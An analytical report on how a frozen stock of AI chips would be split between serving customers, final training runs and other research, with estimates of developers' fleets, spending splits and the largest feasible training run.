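# Competition between inference serving and frontier training for a fixed chip stock

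## What a frozen chip stock is and what competes for it

AI accelerators, or AI chips, are processors built for the arithmetic of neural networks. The best-known families are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. AI developers can use the same chips to train new models or to run finished models for paying customers. In recent years, the chip supply has grown fast enough for the leading developers to expand both uses. A chip stock is frozen when new supply stops. Training and customer use must then share the chips already installed, minus any that later fail.

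Chips differ in speed, so comparing fleets requires a common unit. A fleet's size in H100-equivalents (H100e) is the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same total peak speed. In *AI Chip Users* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI, gives the example of Google's TPUv7, which can do about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100. A million TPUv7s therefore count as about 2.3 million H100e.

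### One chip, two jobs

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and both training and serving it consist mostly of multiplying tables of those numbers with tables that represent text. Each training step begins with a forward pass, in which the chips run a batch of text through the model to predict each next token (the unit of text a model reads or writes, on average somewhat shorter than a word). In the backward pass, they calculate how much each parameter contributed to the error, and then they adjust every parameter slightly. Serving, which means running a finished model to answer customers' requests, needs only the forward pass and leaves the parameters unchanged. The chips process the request, compute one new token, append it and repeat until the answer is complete. A backward pass takes roughly twice the arithmetic of a forward pass, so each token takes about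 three times as much arithmetic in training as in serving the same model.

Serving and training both include the forward pass, so a chip that does one can often do the other. In a 2025 statement reproduced in Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, the Chinese developer DeepSeek said that it served users on all its machines during the daytime peak and moved some of them to research and training at night. Some newer chips are less flexible because they are designed for inference (any running of a trained model, whether for customers, for the developer's own staff or inside training).

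The larger difference is in how the chips work together. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes running a DeepSeek model on 96 H100s in twelve servers, using the open-source serving software SGLang. Each server handled about 52,300 tokens of input and 22,300 tokens of output per second. A company with more customers can add more of these groups, which don't need to communicate with each other. In a training run, all the chips work on one model and must keep exchanging updates to it throughout the run. A hundred thousand H100s could form about a thousand separate groups of the LMSYS size or work on a single training run.

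### Three claims on a developer's chips

Denain and Wu (2026) point out in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the common division of a developer's computing into training and inference leaves out most of what happens before a model exists. It helps to distinguish three uses.

Serving brings in the revenue. The final training run produces the model that the developer releases. Denain and Wu define this run to include pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a huge body of text, and the later stages that refine the model. Research computing outside the final run is everything else a developer computes to make models: experiments at various scales, text that existing models generate for new ones to learn from, failed runs, and models that are never released. Computing outside the final run accounted for most of the research spending at the three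 companies that Denain and Wu examined.

The division matters because a chip's opportunity cost depends on where the chip comes from. Opportunity cost is the value the chip would have produced in the best use it was taken from. Moving a chip out of serving reduces sales, while moving one out of experiments loses no sales today but leaves the developer knowing less about what to train and how.

SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI, states in its share offering prospectus (quoted by Willison, 2026) that it is training its Grok 5 model at its Colossus II data center. The company also reports renting capacity there and at the first Colossus to Anthropic, a competitor. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, though either party can end the deal on 90 days' notice. If SpaceX used that capacity for its own models instead, it would give up the rent.

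The boundaries between the three categories are not clear-cut. For legal purposes, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) count non-public synthetic data towards a model's training total, including samples the developer discards, but exclude exploratory experiments. Denain and Wu list synthetic data among the costs that precede the final run. Cloud companies also sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through their own services, and Epoch AI notes in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) that a developer may be unable to move the chips behind those services to research.

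### Inference inside training

The distinction between training and inference is even less clear in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which the model learns from its own scored attempts. The model receives a task, such as solving a mathematics problem or writing a program that must pass a set of tests, and writes many attempts at it. A checking program or another model scores them, and the chips then adjust the parameters to make the better attempts more likely. Writing the attempts is ordinary inference, and it usually takes up much of the computing because an attempt can run to thousands of tokens, which the model must produce one after another.

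Some software now handles both serving and training. When DeepSeek-V4 came out in April 2026, LMSYS announced open-source tools for serving the model and training it further by reinforcement learning (*DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0*, 2026). One of the two parts was SGLang, a serving program. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) observe that newer methods such as self-play "rely heavily on inference-style computation". Peter Hoeschele, who runs OpenAI's Stargate data center team, said at an event that Muppidi covered for The Information, "Let's stop talking about training versus inference." He said OpenAI's models now ideally go through sampling and training all the time.

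Hoeschele is right about the arithmetic, but a developer still has to choose how to use each chip. A chip generating attempts for a reinforcement-learning run cannot serve customers at the same time, even if the work is nearly identical. If anything, this similarity intensifies the competition, because a developer can move a chip from serving customers to generating training attempts more easily than to a pretraining run.

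### From growing supply to a frozen stock

While supply grows, a developer can start a larger training run without taking computing from its existing customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had access to about 386,000 H100e at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million a year later. The increase of around 1.3 million H100e would have been enough for thirteen runs on 100,000 H100s each. OpenAI also didn't have to take those chips from other companies' existing stock, since the world's stock roughly tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

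Customers lose none of the service they already have when new chips go to training, but those chips could have served them. By 2026 demand was high enough for this to hurt, so any freeze would begin in a market with little spare capacity. Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026) reported that OpenAI had dropped its video model Sora partly to free up computing capacity. *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* (Wang, 2026) reported that C.C. Wei, the chairman of Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), told reporters in June that demand had exceeded what the company could supply.

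Once supply stops, each chip that a developer adds to a training run must come from another use. Moving chips from serving or any other use to one training run is called diversion. The developer may take them from its own customers or researchers, or outbid another company for rented capacity, but other uses always lose as many chips as the run gains.

A halt in leading-edge chip production in Taiwan, through war, blockade or natural disaster, could freeze the chip stock. TSMC held a record 72.5% of the market for making chips to other companies' designs in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). That share covers all kinds of chips and includes TSMC's plants abroad, so it is only a rough indication of how much AI depends on Taiwan. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China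 AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* (September 2026) gives more direct evidence. Nvidia's new Vera Rubin platform relies on 150 supply partners in Taiwan, and OpenAI turned to TSMC for its first chip, Jalapeño. The article expresses doubt that new factories in the United States will make a meaningful difference soon enough.

In a real halt, some production would continue elsewhere, and chips already sold would still be on their way into data centers. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter and 12 million if it takes two. If production had stopped then, the installed stock could still have grown by between a quarter and two-thirds. The stock is best treated as frozen only once this backlog has been installed, which would be months after the event that halted production.

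### How large a run the chips can support

The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations in it, counted in FLOP (one FLOP is one operation). When a developer knows its hardware, it can get this number from a simple identity, which the European Commission also gives to companies that must report their training totals:

run size = chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds

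Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves. It falls well short of 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory, for each other, and for engineers to repair faults.

Take 100,000 H100e. An H100 has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common number format for training. At 30% utilisation, over 100 days (8.64 million seconds), the run comes to

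100,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.30 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

This is about 26 times the 10²⁵ FLOP above which European law presumes that a model may pose systemic risk. By a standard approximation, training a dense language model, which uses all its parameters for every token, takes about six operations per parameter per token. The compute in the example would then be enough to train a model with one trillion parameters on 43 trillion tokens of text.

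The chip count and duration are realistic. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. The utilisation is less certain. For pretraining, Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, which would put the example between 1.3 and 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. They assume much lower values for reinforcement learning, because inference uses the chips less efficiently. A run with a lot of reinforcement learning can therefore occupy the same number of chips for the same time but perform fewer FLOP in total.

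Epoch AI calculates H100-equivalents from peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. An H100 reaches 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in this format, twice its speed in the more precise 16-bit format. Applying the H100's 16-bit speed to a mixed fleet assumes that the other chips also run half as fast in 16-bit as in 8-bit. A developer that trained in 8-bit arithmetic could in principle do up to twice as many operations with the same hardware.

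A developer can also make a run larger by training for longer. Epoch AI's *The longest training run* describes a trade-off in which a developer that starts early can train for longer, while one that waits gets better hardware. Under a freeze, waiting would still bring better training methods but not better hardware, so runs might well lengthen. They were already getting longer by around 30% a year over the past decade, according to an Epoch AI staff member's comment on *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*. The comment added that recent large runs had taken up to 90 days and that naively extrapolating the trend would give nine-month runs by 2030.

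The calculations here nevertheless hold run length near 100 days, so that only the number of chips varies. This has little effect on the estimate of how much chip time training takes from other uses. At equal utilisation, 100,000 chips running for 270 days do the same work as 270,000 chips running for 100 days, and either run takes 27 million chip-days from other uses. The longer run spreads that loss over more time and delays the model.

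### Questions and rival views

Diverting computing to one training run raises three questions: how much firms could divert, what it would cost them, and who would decide. The question of who would decide arises partly because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from cloud companies, and partly because a government might not leave the choice to firms.

There are four main views of what firms would do if they were free to choose. The first is that a developer could do a much larger training run using only its research computing, without taking chips away from serving customers. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* gives this some support, since available computing has grown relative to the size of training runs. The second is that the chips would stay in use for customers, because reasoning models, which write long intermediate text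 before answering, and the agents built on them need much more computing per request. OpenAI's president Greg Brockman predicts in Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI's Plan To Win* that the world will not have enough computing to meet demand. The third is that firms would treat diversion as an ordinary investment, moving chips into training until the lost sales outweigh the revenue a better model would bring in. The fourth is that firms would give up a lot of revenue because they expect AI that improves AI to decide who wins. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, identifies building such AI as the core of Anthropic's business plan.

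## Who uses the installed chips, and for what

If most AI chips are busy serving paying customers, a developer could assemble a much larger training run under a freeze only by turning customers away. How chips are used needs to be checked separately for the world as a whole and for the leading developers, because the two may differ.

### The world's chips

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the five developers with the most computing power had access to less than half of the 12 to 16 million H100e running at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had 20% to 30% of the total. Google and Meta together owned about a third of the world's AI chips, but their AI laboratories, Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, each used only around half of their parent company's chips.

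In September, Epoch AI published separate estimates for the five developers, listing xAI under its new name, SpaceXAI.

| Developer | Median, December 2025 (million H100e) | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | The company's own figures for its power capacity |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's chip purchases and a rough guess at the laboratory's share |
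| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | A competitor's estimate of its power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta's chip purchases and a rough guess at the laboratory's share |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Chip counts at two data centers |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e, which is 38% of the operating stock if installation takes one quarter. If it takes two, the stock is only 12 million and the share rises to 51%. But 51% is too high, because slower installation would also have left Google and Meta with fewer chips running. Reducing their figures to match lowers the total to about 5.6 million, or 47%. The May estimate is therefore still consistent with the newer data, though only barely if installation takes two quarters.

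Epoch AI does not attempt a full breakdown of the remaining chips, but cloud rental is one of a few large uses. Google's chief financial officer said that about half of the company's machine-learning computing went to its cloud business in 2025. Part of that half runs Gemini models for Google's business customers. The rest went to outside companies and amounted to about 1.1 million H100e, by the median figures in Epoch AI's documentation. These companies pay Google for the chips but may use them to train models rather than serve users. Anthropic is one of them, so some of the chips in Google's cloud are already counted in Anthropic's total.

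Another large use is recommendation, choosing the posts, videos and advertisements that each person sees. Recommendation and Meta's other core business used roughly 800,000 H100e at the end of 2025, on Epoch AI's median assumptions. The recommendation models are large transformers, the same kind of neural network that underlies language models, and Meta trains them on thousands of GPUs. Meta credits them with much of a 5% rise in time spent on Facebook and a 30% rise in time spent on Instagram videos. These services are free to use, and advertisers pay Meta more than $200 billion a year. Google's advertising business is similar in size and probably has similar computing needs.

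Smaller developers use some of the rest, as do companies that run open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Other chips are used for work on images, sound, biology and robotics. Epoch AI also knows little about how much computing Microsoft and Amazon use for their own models. At least two smaller developers, MiniMax and Z.ai of China, have spent more on research computing than on inference. Both had to publish detailed accounts when they sold shares in January 2026. From these, Epoch AI calculates that MiniMax spent $142 million on research computing and $38 million on inference in the first nine months of 2025. Z.ai spent $183 million on research computing and $9 million on inference in the first half of that year.

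OpenAI and Anthropic are adding capacity faster than the world as a whole, so their share of the stock is growing. In an illustration from Epoch AI, the two companies start with a combined 20% of the world's computing capacity, and their share grows by a third each year. They would have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. If a freeze came later, the two companies would already have more of the world's chips and could gain fewer by outbidding others.

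### How reliable the estimates are

OpenAI is the only one of the five to have published its power capacity over time, which was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. To convert this into a number of chips, Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's new capacity each year contained the same mix of chips that Nvidia was selling. An H100 with its share of the server and other equipment draws about 1,450 watts, so a megawatt supports about 690 of them. Nvidia's newer GB200 draws about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100e, so a megawatt of GB200s provides about 1,210 H100e. OpenAI's mix averages about 890 H100e per megawatt.

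Epoch AI puts a 90% probability on the 1.9 gigawatts being the power of the computing equipment alone. If the figure also includes cooling and other losses, the true fleet is smaller by a factor of between 1.1 and 1.7. As a check, Epoch AI made a second estimate from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion in 2025 and typical rental prices. This gave 1.64 million H100e, close to the 1.74 million estimated from power. The two methods agreed less closely for the end of 2024, giving 506,000 H100e from spending and 384,000 from power.

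The figure for Anthropic starts from a leaked OpenAI memo to investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI has reasons to skew the number because it competes with Anthropic. The memo also implies that Anthropic had about three-quarters as much power as OpenAI, while its reported cloud spending in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. This may be because Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips than OpenAI paid for Nvidia's. The evidence is firmer for an Indiana campus that Amazon built for Anthropic, which Epoch AI estimates held about 470,000 H100e at the end of 2025.

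For Google, the calculation is

4.98 million H100e owned × 69% running × 46% for DeepMind ≈ 1.58 million H100e.

The 46% is weakly supported because it combines Google's statement about its cloud business with guesses that Gemini takes 35% of the cloud half and that DeepMind takes 57% of the other half. Meta's figure depends on a similar guess, that its AI laboratory used 52% of the chips Meta had running. SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because its owner has disclosed how many chips are in its two Colossus data centers. In its documentation, Epoch AI allows a one-in-three chance that part of the next batch was already running, which raises SpaceXAI's median slightly, to 635,000 H100e.

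Epoch AI gets each interval by drawing a random value for every uncertain quantity from a plausible range, repeating the calculation many times, and keeping the middle 90% of the results. The intervals are therefore only as reliable as the ranges, several of which are based on judgment. The totals count the chips a developer could use, including any that sit idle.

### Research and serving at OpenAI and Anthropic

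How developers divide their spending is the best evidence of what share of their chips serves customers. The size of a developer's fleet doesn't indicate that share.

According to news reports, documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024 put its spending that year at $3 billion for training and $1.8 billion for inference. They also listed $1 billion for research computing, a cost that OpenAI was spreading over several years. The documents relied on projections for the last three months of 2024. Epoch AI assumes that "several" meant two, so that the actual research bill was $2 billion and the total for research and training was $5 billion. On that assumption, inference accounted for 26% of the computing bill. Counting $1 billion for research instead would raise its share only to 31%.

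In 2025, OpenAI split its computing spending roughly evenly between research and serving, with research taking about $8 billion of the $16.3 billion total. Research spending had risen by about 60% in a year, while spending on serving had more than quadrupled. If serving kept growing faster than research in 2026, it now takes more than half of OpenAI's computing.

Anthropic started from a similar position. According to Epoch AI's reading of reports in The Information, it spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference. Epoch AI derived the inference figure from a reported gross margin of 40% on revenue of $4.5 billion, which leaves $2.7 billion in costs, and counted all of that as computing. If part of it paid for something else, inference's share of the two was below the 40% that these figures imply.

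Newer evidence comes from the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Anthropic filed on October 26, as companies do in the United States before they first sell shares to the public. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the six months to the end of June, when its revenue was $16.286 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of this expense went to research and development, and an estimated share of less than a third went to serving customers of Claude, Anthropic's family of models. By that estimate, serving cost less than $3 billion in the half-year.

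| Developer and period | Research computing | Serving | Serving's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 26% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | about 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | most of $8.9 billion | under $3 billion | under a third |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% |
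| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% |

Serving's share of Anthropic's chips seems to have fallen, while at OpenAI it grew. The fall is surprising because one would expect the share to grow when sales are rising so fast. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 14 times that of a year earlier (Parekh 2026, in *AI*).

Part of the fall may come from a change of definition, because the 2025 serving figure may include costs that the 2026 one leaves out. The 2025 figures imply that Anthropic spent 60 cents on serving for each dollar of revenue, and the 2026 figures imply less than 19 cents, though better software, newer chips and higher prices could explain much of that drop. Some independent evidence supports the low 2026 share. Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* puts the company's margin at 85%. If that is the share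 of revenue left after paying for serving, then serving cost about $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, or 27% of the computing bill.

Most of the other figures from the filing cover Anthropic's total computing bill, so they don't show how Anthropic divided it. Forlini (2026) calculates in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic took in a little over two dollars in revenue for every dollar it spent on computing in the second quarter of 2026. Parekh gives the inverse ratio, with computing and infrastructure costs falling from $2.51 per dollar of revenue in early 2025 to 48 cents in that quarter. The research firm Sacra warns in its company profile *Anthropic* that this ratio includes spending beyond serving and doesn't give a gross margin. Much of the improvement came from spreading research costs over far more sales.

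The split is also an estimate because Anthropic uses the same chips for many purposes. Forlini describes software the company built to assign jobs to Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips across several clouds. When a chip can serve customers one hour and run an experiment the next, someone has to choose how to divide its cost between the two.

The first half of 2026 may not be typical of what followed. Anthropic spent $9.863 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Sacra, more than in the previous two quarters together. About $5 billion of that went on short-term capacity at higher prices. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company made an operating loss that quarter after an operating profit of $974 million in the second. If Anthropic bought the extra capacity mainly to keep up with customers,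 serving's share of the bill will have risen.

### Google, Meta and SpaceXAI

Google has not published how DeepMind's computing is split between research and serving, but estimates of Google's fleet put an upper limit on the research share. If Gemini used 35% of the fleet's cloud half to serve businesses, that took about 600,000 H100e. DeepMind's remaining 980,000 or so had to cover research, the consumer chatbot and the AI summaries in Google Search. Research could therefore have used at most about 62% of DeepMind's computing, and less after subtracting what the consumer services used.

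Other evidence suggests that research did use a lot of computing. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $16.76 billion in 2025 on a cost category that is mostly shared AI research. From this, Epoch AI infers, with low confidence, that DeepMind had about a million H100e for research. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that DeepMind's training used roughly 40% of all Google's computing, which would be about 1.4 million H100e. That would leave little of the non-cloud half for anything else, including Google's advertising, so either the estimate is too high or Google measures its cloud share differently. DeepMind's research probably used at least several hundred thousand H100e, but it is unclear whether it used more than serving did.

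The figures for Meta show how its chips are divided between the AI laboratory and the rest of the business, but not how the laboratory divides its own. In early 2025, Meta said that most of its capital spending that year would go to its core business, which includes recommendation. It then hired AI researchers at great expense, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised them more computing per researcher than any competitor offered. Meta has reported the size of some large training runs. For example, it used 32,000 H100s to train Llama 4 Behemoth, which it never released. Those chips were a small part of a laboratory fleet of around a million H100e, but the rest could have been running experiments or Meta's AI products.

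SpaceXAI once used nearly all of its owner's chips but now shares them with paying tenants. Epoch AI assumes that SpaceXAI had both Colossus data centers to itself until May 2026, when Anthropic began renting. By the middle of the year the two sites held about 1.4 million H100e. Anthropic took all of the first site, about 280,000 H100e, and part of the second. Google agreed to rent another 110,000 GPUs from October for $920 million a month, and these are probably also equivalent to about 280,000 H100e. Together, the first site and Google's GPUs would make up about 40% of the mid-year fleet. SpaceX now earns a steady income from the rented chips, but if Anthropic follows its usual split, it uses many of its share for research rather than for serving users.

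### What counts as serving a paying user

The published computing figures for OpenAI and Anthropic treat models hosted by cloud companies differently. Anthropic's totals include the chips that run its hosted models, because it pays for them and counts all the revenue. Microsoft also hosted OpenAI's models, but OpenAI did not pay for those chips and leaves them out of its totals. Epoch AI thinks Microsoft's use could equal up to a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. Adding that much to the 2025 figures would raise serving from 50% to 60% of the computing behind OpenAI's models. Hosted models took about 10% of Anthropic's computing in 2025. Removing them would lower its serving share from 40% to 33%, so Anthropic used more computing for research than for serving either way.

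Epoch AI says that OpenAI serves around a billion people, many of whom use ChatGPT without paying. Serving these free users takes inference chips but brings in no subscription revenue. According to Sacra, OpenAI has begun testing advertisements in the free version and in a cheaper paid plan, which would let it earn money from free users as Meta does. A developer short of chips could limit free use first with little immediate loss of sales, though it would give up future subscribers and advertising.

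A developer's own employees also use its models. Sacra cites a report that Anthropic's chip-design team uses Claude for engineering work. Around 950 Claude agents (programs in which the model carries out a long task by itself) also spent 21 hours searching biological data for Anthropic. At the published price of Anthropic's most expensive model, a customer would have paid at most $10,500 for the tokens they used. Internal use involves the same computation as paid use, but no customer is waiting for the result. Counting all inference as serving would therefore overstate how many chips a developer needs to maintain its sales.

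Finally, a use's share of spending can differ from its share of chips, because prices vary. If a developer spends equal amounts on research and serving but pays $2 an hour for each H100e in research and $1.50 in serving, research has only 43% of the computing capacity. Epoch AI assumed that half the spending meant half the chips when it calculated its figure of about 900,000 H100e for OpenAI's research in 2025. Anthropic's short-term purchases make the problem worse, since whichever use received that expensive capacity will have a larger share of the spending than of the chips.

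### Which version of the premise survives

Most of the world's chips do not serve users of the leading AI models, whether paying or not. Suppose, generously, that at the end of 2025 every chip at DeepMind, Meta's laboratory and SpaceXAI was serving users, along with half of OpenAI's chips and 40% of Anthropic's. Adding the highest estimate for the chips Microsoft uses to host OpenAI's models brings the total to about 5 million H100e, or between 31% and 42% of the operating stock. The true share must be well below that, because DeepMind, Meta's laboratory and SpaceXAI also do research.

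The premise is more plausible if broadened to say that most chips earn money from someone outside the company that runs them, whether a model's user, an advertiser or a cloud tenant. The leading developers' research took up at most about 4.2 million H100e, even if Meta's laboratory and SpaceXAI did only research. That leaves between 65% and 74% of the operating stock for other uses. Many of those chips earned rent or advertising revenue, but some cloud tenants were training their own models, so the broader premise describes who pays for the chips better than how they are used.

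The premise that serving and frontier training compete for a single developer's chips has the weakest support in the most recent evidence. Anthropic spent more on research than on serving in 2025 and again in the first half of 2026, and OpenAI split its computing about evenly between the two in 2025. Either company could have made a training run considerably larger by taking chips from other research before it had to turn away any customers.

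## The view that research computing alone could supply a much larger run

If the final training run normally uses a small share of research computing, a developer can postpone other research for a few months and give those chips to the run without losing sales. The smaller the run's usual share, the more it could grow. The larger run may or may not produce a better model, depending on what the postponed research was for.

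### How small the final run is

Denain and Wu compared three companies' annual spending on research computing with the cost of the final training runs for their released models. The spending figures for MiniMax and Z.ai come from the documents for their share offerings. A developer pays for most of the computing months before a model's release, so they matched each year of spending with the models released in the 12-month period that began one quarter later.

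For most of the models, they had to work out the cost from the size of the run:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The division gives the number of chip-hours. Denain and Wu assumed 15% to 35% utilisation in pretraining and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. For reinforcement learning, their main text gives a utilisation of 5% to 20%, but their appendix gives 1% to 10%. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with random values from these ranges. Halving the assumed utilisation doubles a run's estimated cost.

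| Company | Research computing in the year studied | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on one model, Hailuo 02, whose final run could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Leaving out the Hailuo family lowers the share to 12.2%, which is too low because the research behind those models is still counted in the total. The total is also uncertain, since Denain and Wu give $141 million for twelve months while another Epoch AI estimate gives $142 million for nine. If the nine-month figure is right, the final runs' share was smaller. Z.ai's total leaves out computing on its own hardware, so its true share is probably below 12.3%.

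The OpenAI figure is for 2024 and covers several models. Epoch AI put the total cost of the final runs of GPT-4.5, GPT-4o, the video model Sora Turbo, the first reasoning models and some smaller releases at about $500 million. GPT-4.5 alone comes to nearly $400 million at the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges for chips, days and price. The $3 billion that OpenAI classed as training was about six times the cost of all these runs, even without counting what it classed as research.

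A yearly average doesn't show how many chips a run occupies while it lasts. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's fleet grew from 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later. If it grew at a constant rate, it had about 200,000 in mid-2024, when OpenAI was probably training GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s. The run would have taken between a fifth and a half of the fleet. OpenAI has probably already done something close to what this view proposes, so it has less room to enlarge a run than the 9.6% suggests.

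These are shares of spending, and the final runs' share of the arithmetic is probably higher. Chips used for experiments spend more time idle, because jobs fail and researchers stop to find bugs or decide what to try next. If final runs take 10% of the spending at 30% utilisation, and everything else averages 15% utilisation, the final runs do 18% of the arithmetic. The spending share is still the better guide to the effect of diverting chips from experiments to a final run, because it roughly tracks chip time. A diverted chip would run at the final run's higher utilisation and, in this example, do twice as much arithmetic.

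Newer disclosures about research computing don't separate out the final run. Anthropic probably spent about as much on research computing in the first half of 2026 as OpenAI did in all of 2024, judging by Downing's account of Anthropic's filing. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave a snapshot of how the company allocates its computing. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that safety research took about 6% of Anthropic's research computing in one week of July. Anthropic calls this a conservative count because it excludes work that improves both safety and capability. The final run's share could have risen or fallen since 2024.

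### What the rest of research computing does

Much of the remainder goes to experiments that help a developer choose its recipe, meaning the model's design, data mix and training settings. Researchers typically train a series of small models, each several times larger than the last, plot how the error falls as computing increases, and extend the line to the size they plan to build. If a new recipe gives a better line than the old one, they try it at a larger scale. The largest of these trials, called derisking runs, are meant to catch problems before the developer commits months of chip time.

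Existing models generate text that goes directly into the new model's final training run, so a developer that stops generating it early has less training data.

AI agents that do research are a newer use. According to IT之家, Anthropic announced in September that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Its agents made more than a billion decisions in August.

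A developer can postpone some of these uses more easily than others. Work on the recipe and data for the coming run mostly has to happen before the run starts. Once it is under way, most experiments are for the next model. A developer could therefore finish preparing one model, then suspend work on its successor and move the chips used for that work into the run.

### How large the run could be

OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, and research used roughly half. A run of 120 days is near the middle of the range that Epoch AI gives for GPT-4.5. If all the research chips worked on one such run at 30% utilisation, its size would be

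871,500 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.30 × 1.037 × 10⁷ ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

In mid-2026, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known training run.

| Share of OpenAI's research chips | H100e | Run size (FLOP) | Multiple of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 87,000 | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 0.5 |
| A quarter | 218,000 | 6.7 × 10²⁶ | 1.3 |
| Half | 436,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 2.7 |
| All | 872,000 | 2.7 × 10²⁷ | 5.4 |

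A training run on a tenth of OpenAI's research chips would not have matched Grok 4's training compute, and a run on a quarter would have exceeded it only slightly. OpenAI would have needed about 37% of its research chips to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. In September 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative opened *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), which asked whether anyone would train a model with that much compute before June 2027.

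The estimate for all the research chips could be off by a factor of two. OpenAI's fleet may have been 1.25 to 2.19 million H100e, which gives 1.9 to 3.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Utilisation of 15% would halve the central figure, and training in 8-bit arithmetic could double it. The kind of training matters even more, because at the 5% to 20% utilisation that Denain and Wu's main text gives for reinforcement learning, the same chips would do only 0.4 to 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 120 days. If most of a run were reinforcement learning, a developer could use all its research chips and still fall short of Grok 4's total.

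Whether 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP counts as much larger depends on the comparison. It is about 13 times the compute used to train GPT-4.5, assuming that run also had 30% utilisation and the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges are right. But Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, somebody would have completed a training run of this size about a year after Grok 4, which came out in July 2025.

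A developer may already have used its research computing for a much larger run without disclosing it, since developers often keep the size of their runs secret. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that Anthropic's Mythos costs about five times more, which suggests a model about five times larger. Prices also reflect demand and profit margins, so this is weak evidence about the size of the run.

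The fleets have also grown since the end of 2025. OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that OpenAI's compute spending triples each year and Anthropic's quadruples. If OpenAI had three times as many research chips when a freeze began, every run in the table would be three times as large.

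Single sites are also approaching the scale of these runs, which matters because networks limit how many sites can train one model together. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculated how many such runs the largest site could complete each month. Lee expected SpaceX's Colossus 2 to more than double that number by the end of 2026, and Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to exceed 225 a month by the end of 2027.

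### The risk of a larger but worse model

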